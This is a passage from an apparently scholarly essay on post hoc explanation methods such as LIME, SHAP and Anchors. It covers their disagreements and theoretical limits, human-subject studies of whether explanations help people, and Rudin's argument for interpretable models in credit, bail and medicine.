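| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same rank | 0.33 |
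| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two rankings of chosen features, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features in the same order | 0.67 |

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP (the model-agnostic version of SHAP) and four methods that use gradients (the slopes of the model's output). They used enough copies for the explanations to stabilize, or far more than earlier work recommended, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement among the methods.

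For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple records. Feature agreement was higher, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, so two random lists would share 71% of their features on average. Disagreement was worse for a network that sorts news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank.

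On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over the patches. Two of the gradient methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001 with each other over individual pixels.

In a separate study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of the answers about resolving disagreements, they either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. When methods disagree, a company can also pick whichever explanation suits it.

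*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the black box so that different explainers agree about it. This could spare users some confusion, but explainers that agree can still be wrong.

### Why the methods disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, all approximate the black box with a simple model. The methods differ in the neighbourhood where they try to match it and in how they measure the error. This explains why the "not bad" review got three different pairs of weights earlier, and another neighbourhood even reverses their signs:

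| Versions of the review that count | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| The full review and those with one word deleted | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| All four, with LIME's weights halved per deleted word | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| All four, with SHAP's formula | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| The empty review and those with one word added | −0.10 | −0.40 |

The linear model behind the first row matches the black box exactly on three versions, but predicts −0.4 for the empty review, where the black box gives 0.5. The linear model behind the last row matches it exactly on the empty review and the single words, but predicts 0 for "not bad", where the black box gives 0.9.

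Han and colleagues proved that if no simple model matches the black box everywhere, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in another, so no method is best for every neighbourhood. Users therefore have to decide which changes to the input they care about before they choose a method. The result doesn't justify every disagreement between explanations, since some come from sampling noise or from faults such as LIME's bins.

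### A limit on what attributions can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a user can infer from an attribution how the model would respond to a change in the input. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the given input and its average output over some reference data. It is linear if its values for the sum of two models equal the sum of its values for each model.

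The theorem also assumes that the black box could be any model from a fairly rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, for some questions about the model's behaviour near the input, a user of the attribution cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing.

Two models that use only income show why. Suppose an applicant earns $33,000, the middle of the bin from $25,000 to $41,000, and incomes are spread evenly across the bin. Both models give her a 30% risk of default. Within the bin, each extra $1,000 lowers the risk by one percentage point in model A and raises it by one point in model B. Outside the bin, the models are identical. Their average outputs are therefore equal, so SHAP gives her income the same value in both. Nobody could tell from that value whether a $2,000 raise would reduce her risk to 28% or increase it to 32%.

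The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME isn't complete. Its weights for "not bad" add up to 0.7, but the review scores only 0.4 more than an empty one. LIME still fails in the example, because with the default bins its weight depends only on the average output in each bin, and these averages are the same for both models.

The theorem describes the worst case, so attributions may still be informative about many real models. But running the model again with an income of $35,000 answers the applicant's question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise found that once the user has a specific question, running the model repeatedly can work better than more complicated attribution methods.

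## Do these explanations help people judge a model?

Explanations might help people predict a model's output for a new input, find its faults, or make better decisions with its advice. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a loan officer could learn to predict a model's outputs perfectly and still not notice when they are wrong. In experiments with people, explanations have helped most with finding faults that are easy to recognise and least with making decisions.

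### Finding faults

To see whether LIME would expose a bad classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

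They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the model had mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the model in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the questions again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same ten photographs.

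| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably caused much of this change. But no group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the study can't separate the effect of LIME from that of a second look. The model's two mistakes both suggested that it relied on snow, and 12 students had already suspected this. Reliance on snow is also an ideal fault for LIME to expose, because snow obviously has nothing to do with the animal and fills only certain patches of the picture, whereas a sepia tone would cover all of it.

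In another test, crowd workers chose between two classifiers trained on the newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity. Before training one of them, Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of the features that help only within that dataset, which include message headers and the names of frequent posters.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
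| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who tested the classifiers only on newsgroup messages would choose the original, which is not much better than chance on web pages. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. They compared the two classifiers' explanations of six messages, each explanation containing at most six words, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world.

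Four groups of 100 workers tried to identify the better classifier. Two groups saw LIME explanations, and two saw explanations from a simpler method that removes words one at a time. Within each pair, one group saw messages chosen by submodular pick and the other saw randomly chosen ones. All four groups did well, and the group with LIME and submodular pick did best. Since the simpler method also worked well, the result is stronger evidence for showing people which words matter than for LIME in particular. No group made the choice without explanations.

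Ribeiro and colleagues also asked workers to repair the original classifier. Ten workers each read ten explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained it once per worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more workers. After another round, they had 250 classifiers. Accuracy improved on the web pages, which the workers had never seen, and each classifier took only about 11 minutes of human work.

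The word-removal experiment is the best evidence of practical value in the LIME paper, because it measures an improvement in the model instead of the participants' opinions. Workers removed about 200 words per classifier when submodular pick chose the messages they saw, compared with 157 when the messages were random, and the resulting classifiers were more accurate. But the experiment doesn't show how well the workers would have done with, say, a list of the most common words in the messages.

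In all three tests, the researchers knew that the model had a fault and that a person could recognise it in an explanation. A developer usually doesn't know whether the model has one. Some faults also produce explanations that look reasonable. If errors in a bank's records led a model to give income too much weight, LIME would list "income" among the reasons for a prediction, as it might for a sound model.

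### Predicting the model's output

Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students looked at ten of a model's predictions and then tried to predict its output for ten new records. They did this again after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two. They were supposed to answer only if very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Each student used anchors on one dataset and LIME on another. A similar test, with one round of explanations, used a system that answers questions about pictures.

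The table shows how often the students were right when they answered, and how often they answered at all.

| Data (explanations seen) | Right: none | Right: LIME | Right: anchors | Answered: none | Answered: LIME | Answered: anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (1) | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% | 79.6% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Income (2) | – | 89.9% | 87.4% | – | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Rearrest (1) | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 63.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
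| Rearrest (2) | – | 72.9% | 95.8% | – | 63.1% | 45.4% |
| First picture | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 39.8% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Second picture | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 30.8% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

Students with anchors were usually right when they answered, and they knew when the rule did not apply. Students with LIME did slightly better on the rearrest data after one explanation and on the income data after two. Students with anchors were also faster. After two explanations on the income data, they averaged 10.5 seconds per prediction, compared with 37.8 seconds with LIME.

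Multiplying the two percentages gives the approximate share of all cases that the students predicted correctly. After one explanation on the income data, this was 43% with anchors, 61% with LIME and 44% with no explanation. Students with LIME got more cases right in total than students with anchors in all six comparisons, but they also made more mistakes in five of them and about as many in the other. Anchors are therefore better for someone who can skip unclear cases, such as an auditor who wants a few reliable statements about a model. Someone who has to predict every case might do better with LIME.

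Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal identified two problems with this design in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Letting people skip cases favours explanations that apply to very few cases. People can also predict an accurate model's output well by guessing the true answer, without understanding the model. In addition, the round without explanations always came first, so some of the later improvement may have come from practice.

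Hase and Bansal designed a stricter test. Their participants, 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, had to answer every question, and the model was wrong in half the cases. In one version, they studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the other version, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted whether the output would change if the input were altered in a particular way.

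The table shows how much explanations changed participants' accuracy over both versions, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The models were neural networks.

| | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| Change with LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Change with Anchors | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) |

Only LIME on the income records made a clear difference. Even that result is uncertain, because Hase and Bansal tested ten combinations of method and dataset with about four participants each. If no method had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 13% chance of at least one result this strong. The intervals are also too wide to rule out a useful effect of Anchors. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the participants with a trained program and got the same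 order on the income records, with LIME ahead of Anchors and both ahead of no explanation.

Showing people several kinds of explanation together didn't clearly help either. Combining LIME, Anchors and two other methods raised their accuracy by 3.8 points on reviews and 0.3 points on income records, but both gains were well within the margin of error.

One of Hase and Bansal's examples shows how LIME and Anchors can both fail. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and an altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", which the altered review doesn't contain, so the rule gave participants no information about that review. LIME listed five words, including the three that had changed, but with such small weights that the change seemed unlikely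 to matter. After seeing explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 participants answered correctly.

The participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7. LIME got the highest average rating for reviews, 4.8, although it improved accuracy on them by only one point. Overall, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people did better with the explanations they rated more highly. This is a reason to distrust studies that ask users only whether they liked an explanation. In the Anchors study, two students thought they had been more precise with LIME, but both had been more precise with anchors.

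### Making better decisions

When a person makes the final decision, an explanation is meant to help them accept good advice and reject bad advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked at earlier studies in which explanations had made people more accurate. In every study it listed, the model alone was more accurate than the person with the model. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with a model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with that model more often would have improved their accuracy, even if it gave them no insight.

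Bansal and colleagues, including Ribeiro, therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that people would gain little by blindly following the model. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to classify beer or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that counted most towards the model's answer.

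On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%, which was not a significant difference. On the other two tasks, explanations also did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the model's answer and confidence.

Better explanations might not solve this problem. One of the researchers picked out convincing phrases from the reviews by hand, and these did not improve accuracy significantly more than LIME's highlights did. On the beer reviews, though, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked phrases found the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

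The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For example, a review might begin with praise and end with a complaint. If the model calls it positive and highlights the praise, a hurried reader may not read as far as the complaint. On the book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did 5% better when the model was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easier to spot.

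An invented example shows how much the result depends on the quality of the model's advice. Suppose that, without explanations, a loan officer decides correctly in 92% of cases when her model is right and in 70% when it is wrong. With explanations, she agrees with the model more often, so these figures become 94% and 60%.

| Cases out of 100 in which the model is right | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
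|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 94 |
| 84 | 88.5 | 88.6 |
| 50 | 81 | 77 |

A study that includes only correct advice will find that these explanations help. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has this weakness, and acknowledges that it tested only cases in which the advice was right. The last row is the most worrying, because a bank that doesn't know its model has become unreliable would have no reason to stop showing explanations.

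Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce this over-reliance by highlighting the evidence for both answers when the model was unsure. People then agreed less often with its uncertain answers, but doubting the model helps only if they can find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Training in data science may not protect people from trusting a model too much. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations misled data scientists into overtrusting models for deployment. However, that research measured their stated trust, not the quality of their decisions.

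Medical experts have had similar difficulties. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw only the predictions. Both groups read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

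Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. That figure combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations. A summary on pslhub, a patient-safety website, reports that accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the model was systematically biased, and that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The trial used image-based explanations and written patient cases, so it is only indirect evidence about LIME or hospital care. But one of the main reasons people want explanations is to detect biased models, and in this trial the explanations did not help clinicians do that.

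A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight (15.7%) of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The last increase was not significant, and the surgeons always saw the map last, so it might have come from extra time with the scan.

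Another of the eight studies compared LIME with counterfactual explanations (here, altered images) and with a method that uses the model's internals. The 118 participants were not medical experts. Those who saw counterfactuals scored significantly higher on measures of understanding, trust and satisfaction, though higher trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

Some experiments do find that explanations improve performance. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. Those with explanations identified defective products more precisely than those who saw only the model's output, and they took no longer, at about 4.5 seconds per image. One possible reason this result differs from those of the review tasks is that defects are easy to verify. If an explanation highlights a scratch,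 the inspector can check whether it is there. A loan officer has no similar way to check whether missed payments should count for as much as they do in the model.

Other results are closer to those of Bansal and colleagues. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared the decisions of people given no model, a model's predictions, or both predictions and explanations. The predictions tended to help, but adding explanations had no specific benefit. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of such experiments, found that explanations improved joint accuracy or reduced over-reliance in some experiments and made no difference in others.

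### Do people judge readable models better?

If post hoc explanations often fail to help, people might do better with a model they can read directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants could see its coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only its output. The researchers chose apartments so that the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded price for almost all of them. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the model looked rather than what it predicted.

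In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than those shown the eight-feature black box, although doing so would have improved their estimates of ordinary apartments.

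An apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms tested whether people could catch the model's mistakes. The model priced it far too high because it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. All groups overestimated the price, but people who could see the coefficients corrected the model less than people with a black box. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the strange layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who weren't warned, those who could see the coefficients again corrected the model less than those who couldn't, but the warning left no significant difference between the groups. The third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before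 they saw the model, also found no significant difference. A bank could easily adopt both measures, since a program can flag unusual applications and a loan officer can write down her own judgement first.

The amount of information seems to matter too, because a fully open model can still be too much for someone to take in while making a decision. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the largest errors in their own estimates for ordinary apartments.

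These experiments involved laypeople and one kind of model. Professionals who use a short rule list every day might notice more. The participants also had only a moment to look for a fault that nobody had mentioned, unlike a developer or auditor who examines a model before anyone uses it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did examine their model beforehand. They could see from the coefficients that it added $350,000 to the predicted price of any apartment for an extra bathroom, so they knew which apartments it would get wrong.

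## Why replace black boxes instead of explaining them?

Rudin argues that judges, doctors, lenders and others who make high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models instead of explained black boxes. She thinks that post hoc explanations are often wrong or incomplete, and that a black box causes problems in use even when its explanation is right. Her case is strongest if an interpretable model would be about as accurate as the black box. She believes this is usually true for data with meaningful features, such as loan or criminal records. The next section examines that claim. She accepts black boxes as a research tool, for instance to find out how accurate a model of a dataset could be.

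### Must an explanation be wrong somewhere?

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong," because if an explanation matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box. For example, if a ten-line rule list gave the same answer as the bank's 400 trees for every possible applicant, the bank could delete the trees and use the list.

This is true of a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model. But a statement about part of a model's behaviour can be exactly true without replacing the model. In the animal example, a solver proved that the model classifies every animal that gives milk as a mammal, though this doesn't tell us how it classifies animals that don't, such as toads. A counterfactual is also true if someone has checked it by running the model. So explanations don't have to be wrong, although LIME's usually are to some extent, because its linear model can differ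 from the black box even on the input it explains.

Rudin then imagines an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. Because a tenth of the explanations are wrong, she concludes that people cannot trust them, and therefore cannot trust the black box.

This conclusion is too quick, because the bank knows what both models output for each applicant and can withhold the explanation whenever they disagree. The greater danger is that both models give the same output for different reasons, as with the surrogate that used years in the job, and the 90% figure doesn't measure how often this happens.

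Suppose instead that 90% of explanations give the right main reason, but nobody can tell which ones. If the bank rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them get a wrong reason, and some may spend years fixing the wrong thing. But an auditor who sees the postcode given as the main reason in 300 of the 1,000 explanations knows that at most 100 of those are wrong, so the model relied mainly on the postcode for at least 200 applicants. Whether a 10% error rate is acceptable therefore depends on who is using the explanations.

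A black box can also be trustworthy even when an explanation of it is not. The bank may have good evidence from past loans that its model predicts defaults accurately, and a bad explanation does not change that evidence.

### Can a false explanation give real understanding?

The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that LIME's linear models calculate differently from the black box and sometimes give different predictions, but he argues that people can still learn something real from them. He compares them to idealisations in science, which are deliberate falsehoods that make a theory more useful. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as if they did not attract each other. They do, but this hardly matters at low pressure and high temperature, and a student who learns the law understands gases better. A well-known model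 of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually.

Fleisher thinks LIME resembles these models in what it leaves out. It replaces a complicated calculation with a simple one, and it sets the weights of unimportant features to zero so that people can see those features made little difference. It also ignores drastic changes to the input, because small changes are more useful to someone who wants a better result next time.

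The comparison with the gas law works only if LIME leaves out the right things. Physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressure and use a different equation there, but LIME users have no similar way to know when an explanation fails. In Amoukou and Brunel's tests, LIME often ranked features that played no part in a prediction above features that did. With its default settings for tabular data, LIME also averages over most of the data's range instead of focusing on small changes.

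Fleisher says people understand a decision if they accept an explanation of it and can use its information about causes. Hase and Bansal tested something close to this by asking people to predict a model's output, and the only clear improvement came from LIME on income records. So Fleisher has shown that false explanations could give understanding, but not that LIME's usually do. He claims little more than this, and concedes that successful uses may be rare now. He also sets a stricter standard for explanations given to people affected by a decision. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, her low income must be the actual reason for the decision.

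Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is not a fault, but finds that LIME and SHAP fail as idealisations. She contrasts the gas law, which distorts only what makes no difference to the result, with a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This assumption changed the result, putting too much of the blame on farms, and was later dropped.

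Sullivan suggests ways to test whether an explanation meets this standard. One is to compare its outputs with the black box's. She cites tests in which the best method reached only about 85% agreement and LIME often did worse. Another is to remove every feature the explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the black box's decision stays the same. She knew of no experiment that tested this directly, but other researchers had built classifiers that hid their most important feature from both LIME and SHAP.

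The review "not bad" shows how an explanation can fail the removal test. If the user limits LIME to one word, it picks "not" and leaves out "bad". But removing "bad" from the review lowers the black box's score from 0.9 to 0.4, which changes the prediction from positive to negative. Anchors would not have returned "not" alone, because it runs a similar test on every rule and requires 95% of the altered copies to keep the same prediction. Sullivan thinks this kind of probabilistic standard could be good enough for debugging a model, but perhaps not for a user who wants the actual reason for a decision.

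### Does COMPAS use race?

An explanation can match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin's main example involves COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), the secret rearrest score. Experts designed it using surveys, not a standard machine-learning algorithm.

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. As part of its analysis, it fitted a linear model to the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that the scores depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that this doesn't show COMPAS uses race. COMPAS seems to be non-linear, so a linear model could show an effect of race that isn't in the formula.

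For example, an invented score that depends only on age gives 8 points at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 2 at age 40. The linear model is 13 − 0.3 × age, plus 1 point for anyone in group A.

| Group | Age | Actual score | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| A | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 30 | 4 | 4 |

The linear model takes age into account and matches every score, yet it wrongly adds a point for belonging to group A. The actual score falls faster between ages 20 and 30 than between 30 and 40. A straight line cannot follow that curve, so the model uses group membership to make up the difference. For a 30-year-old from group A, the actual score would be 4, but the linear model would give 5.

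However, ProPublica's best-known finding did not depend on its linear model. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. These figures come from counting scores and arrests, so they hold whether or not race is an input to COMPAS. Rudin is right that ProPublica could not infer from a linear model how COMPAS works, but her objection does not apply to the difference in error rates.

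Rudin says only that COMPAS might not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Publishing the formula would settle that question and let people argue about the actual rules. It would not make the error rates equal, since even a formula that uses only age and past arrests can make more mistakes of one kind about one group.

The example is a weaker objection to LIME than to surrogates fitted to existing records. ProPublica had only the recorded scores. LIME would have varied race independently of age and criminal history, so it would have been less likely to make this mistake.

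Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. These terms would suit LIME, since its weights for tabular data are differences between average outputs. A lender who tells an applicant "our model tends to give a higher risk to people with missed payments" also claims less than one who says "we refused you because of your missed payments".

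### Where a model looks and what it does there

Even a correct explanation can leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two almost identical heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them to distinguish a dog from a musical instrument. She also criticises researchers who show a map only for the correct category, even though a map for a wrong one might look just as sensible.

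LIME avoids part of this problem because it explains each category separately. But it still shows only that a patch matters, not which property of the patch the network responds to.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that whether this gap is serious depends on the data. If an explanation highlights a kidney in a scan, the doctor can't tell whether the network recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. If an explanation of a patient's record names body-mass index and glucose, the doctor knows what those mean and can consider whether they make sense as reasons. Even then, the explanation may not show how the two work together.

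Rudin's alternative for images is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training images. The network uses these similarities to reach its answer, rather than to explain it afterwards. But the network learns how to measure similarity, so a person may see that it matched two throats without knowing whether the match was due to colour, texture or lighting.

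An explanation that shows only which parts of an image a model uses can still reveal a fault. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that responded to the word "portable" printed on some images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. She writes that even explaining the black box would have exposed this. Her objection is therefore stronger when people use an explanation to justify a particular decision than when developers use it to look for obvious errors.

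### Facts that the score leaves out

Judges and loan officers often have information that a model doesn't use. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to combine that with the score. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the model were transparent, they could see which factors it leaves out.

The loan officer can correct the bank's point score by hand. If she learns that the applicant's missed payments were the bank's own mistake, she can subtract the two points for them, which lowers the risk from 26.9% to 4.7%. With a black box, she could correct the entry and run the model again only if the bank's software allowed it.

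A fact the model leaves out is harder to deal with. A judge could see from a transparent score that the seriousness of the crime isn't included, but not how much a serious crime should add. A published list of COMPAS's inputs would also reveal that omission. The formula would help more with preventing double counting. A judge who thinks a defendant is risky because he is young could see how much the score had already added for his age.

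Rudin has a good argument for telling judges what a score includes, but people may not use that information well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments give reason to doubt that seeing the formula would be enough.

### Is a long form the same problem as a secret formula?

COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, which people type in by hand. Rudin points out that if each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. If errors are independent, the figure is about 73% (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A typing mistake could therefore cause two people in identical situations to be treated differently. Many such errors will not change the result, but Rudin reports that some have determined bail decisions.

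This is mainly an argument against long forms. Publishing the formula would not reduce typing errors, and only 3.9% of the forms for a secret model with four entries would contain an error. Interpretable models are often short, but Rudin's own readable credit model has hundreds of conditions and could need many inputs.

Secrecy makes errors harder to correct. A defendant who gets a copy of the form can check the entries, but without the formula he can't show that a wrong entry changed his score. He also doesn't know which of the 130 entries to check most carefully.

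Rudin adds that a black box with an explanation gives developers two models to troubleshoot. If LIME's explanation is that a new job lowers an applicant's risk, the developer has to find out whether the model behaves that way for people like her or whether the explanation depends on applicants who don't exist. The extra work can be worthwhile, as it was when LIME exposed the classifier that recognised wolves by snow. A readable model doesn't require this check because it needs no second model to explain it.

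### Testing a model instead of understanding it

Medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. London (2019) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions* that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century, but its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on plausible theories. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

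London concludes that accuracy should matter more than explanation when people don't understand the underlying causes well. Choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler can lead to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. He proposes that regulators approve a model only for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers would test it on data from different settings, compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it.

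A model of pneumonia risk shows why the choice of task matters. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it, while 10% of other patients die. A model that gives asthmatic patients a 5% risk will do well in any test on past records. If a hospital uses that model to decide who can go home, it will deny asthmatic patients the care that kept their risk low.

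London replies that the model correctly predicted deaths under standard care, and that the hospital would be using it for a task nobody had validated it for. This is right, but someone has to notice the difference between the two tasks before patients are harmed. A point score that subtracted points for asthma would make a doctor ask why, and a good post hoc explanation might do the same. London also warns that people may mistake an association in a readable model for a cause and conclude that asthma protects patients.

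Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations are no substitute for thorough validation. According to Cinà and colleagues, the three hold that explanations can be useful for understanding a model's general behaviour but not for judging individual cases, because doctors often cannot tell whether an explanation of one case is sensible and fall back on intuition. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by Ghassemi, also recommends explanations for auditing and monitoring systems. This fits the experiments described earlier, in which explanations helped people find faults more than they improved decisions.

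Cinà and colleagues answer that hospitals don't have to choose between validation and explanation. They also question the comparison with drugs. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the operator has to understand the machine well enough to prevent certain failures. And although medicine tolerates ignorance about some drugs, that doesn't make the ignorance desirable.

Trials also have limits. They are slow and expensive, their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice, and their results can become outdated. Rudin similarly points out that a model's accuracy can drop when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment. Cinà and colleagues therefore suggest using explanations to reject clinically implausible models before a trial begins. This could save time and protect patients, but an unfaithful explanation could make a sound model look implausible, and medical experts can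 be wrong about what is plausible, as the history of mastectomy shows.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations.

These positions are closer to Rudin's than they first appear. London objects to giving up accuracy for a simpler model, but this objection doesn't apply when an interpretable model is just as accurate. Cinà and colleagues defend post hoc explanations but also recommend a simple, readable model whenever possible.

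London's argument also applies better to diagnosis than to bail or credit. A patient mostly wants the diagnosis to be right, but a defendant may also want to dispute the reasons for his detention, which he can't do with evidence that the score is accurate on average.

### Why organisations keep using black boxes

Rudin thinks profit is the hardest obstacle to remove. A company can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but few customers would keep paying for three rules they could write on a card. The company also loses nothing even if an error in its complicated score keeps a prisoner in jail for extra years. She compares such companies to the credit-rating agencies whose misjudgements contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

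Her other example is BreezoMeter, whose air-quality predictions Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities while several other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Because the model is proprietary, outsiders could not find out what went wrong. Publishing it might not have prevented the error, but it would have let them look for the cause.

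Some people defend keeping models secret because it stops applicants from gaming them. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who raises her credit score also becomes a better borrower. This would be true if the score used only causes of repayment, but predictive models also use features that only correlate with the outcome, as Rudin acknowledges for rearrest. If people who have lived at one address for years tend to repay their loans, an applicant could give her parents' old address without becoming any more reliable, so publishing the score could make it less accurate.

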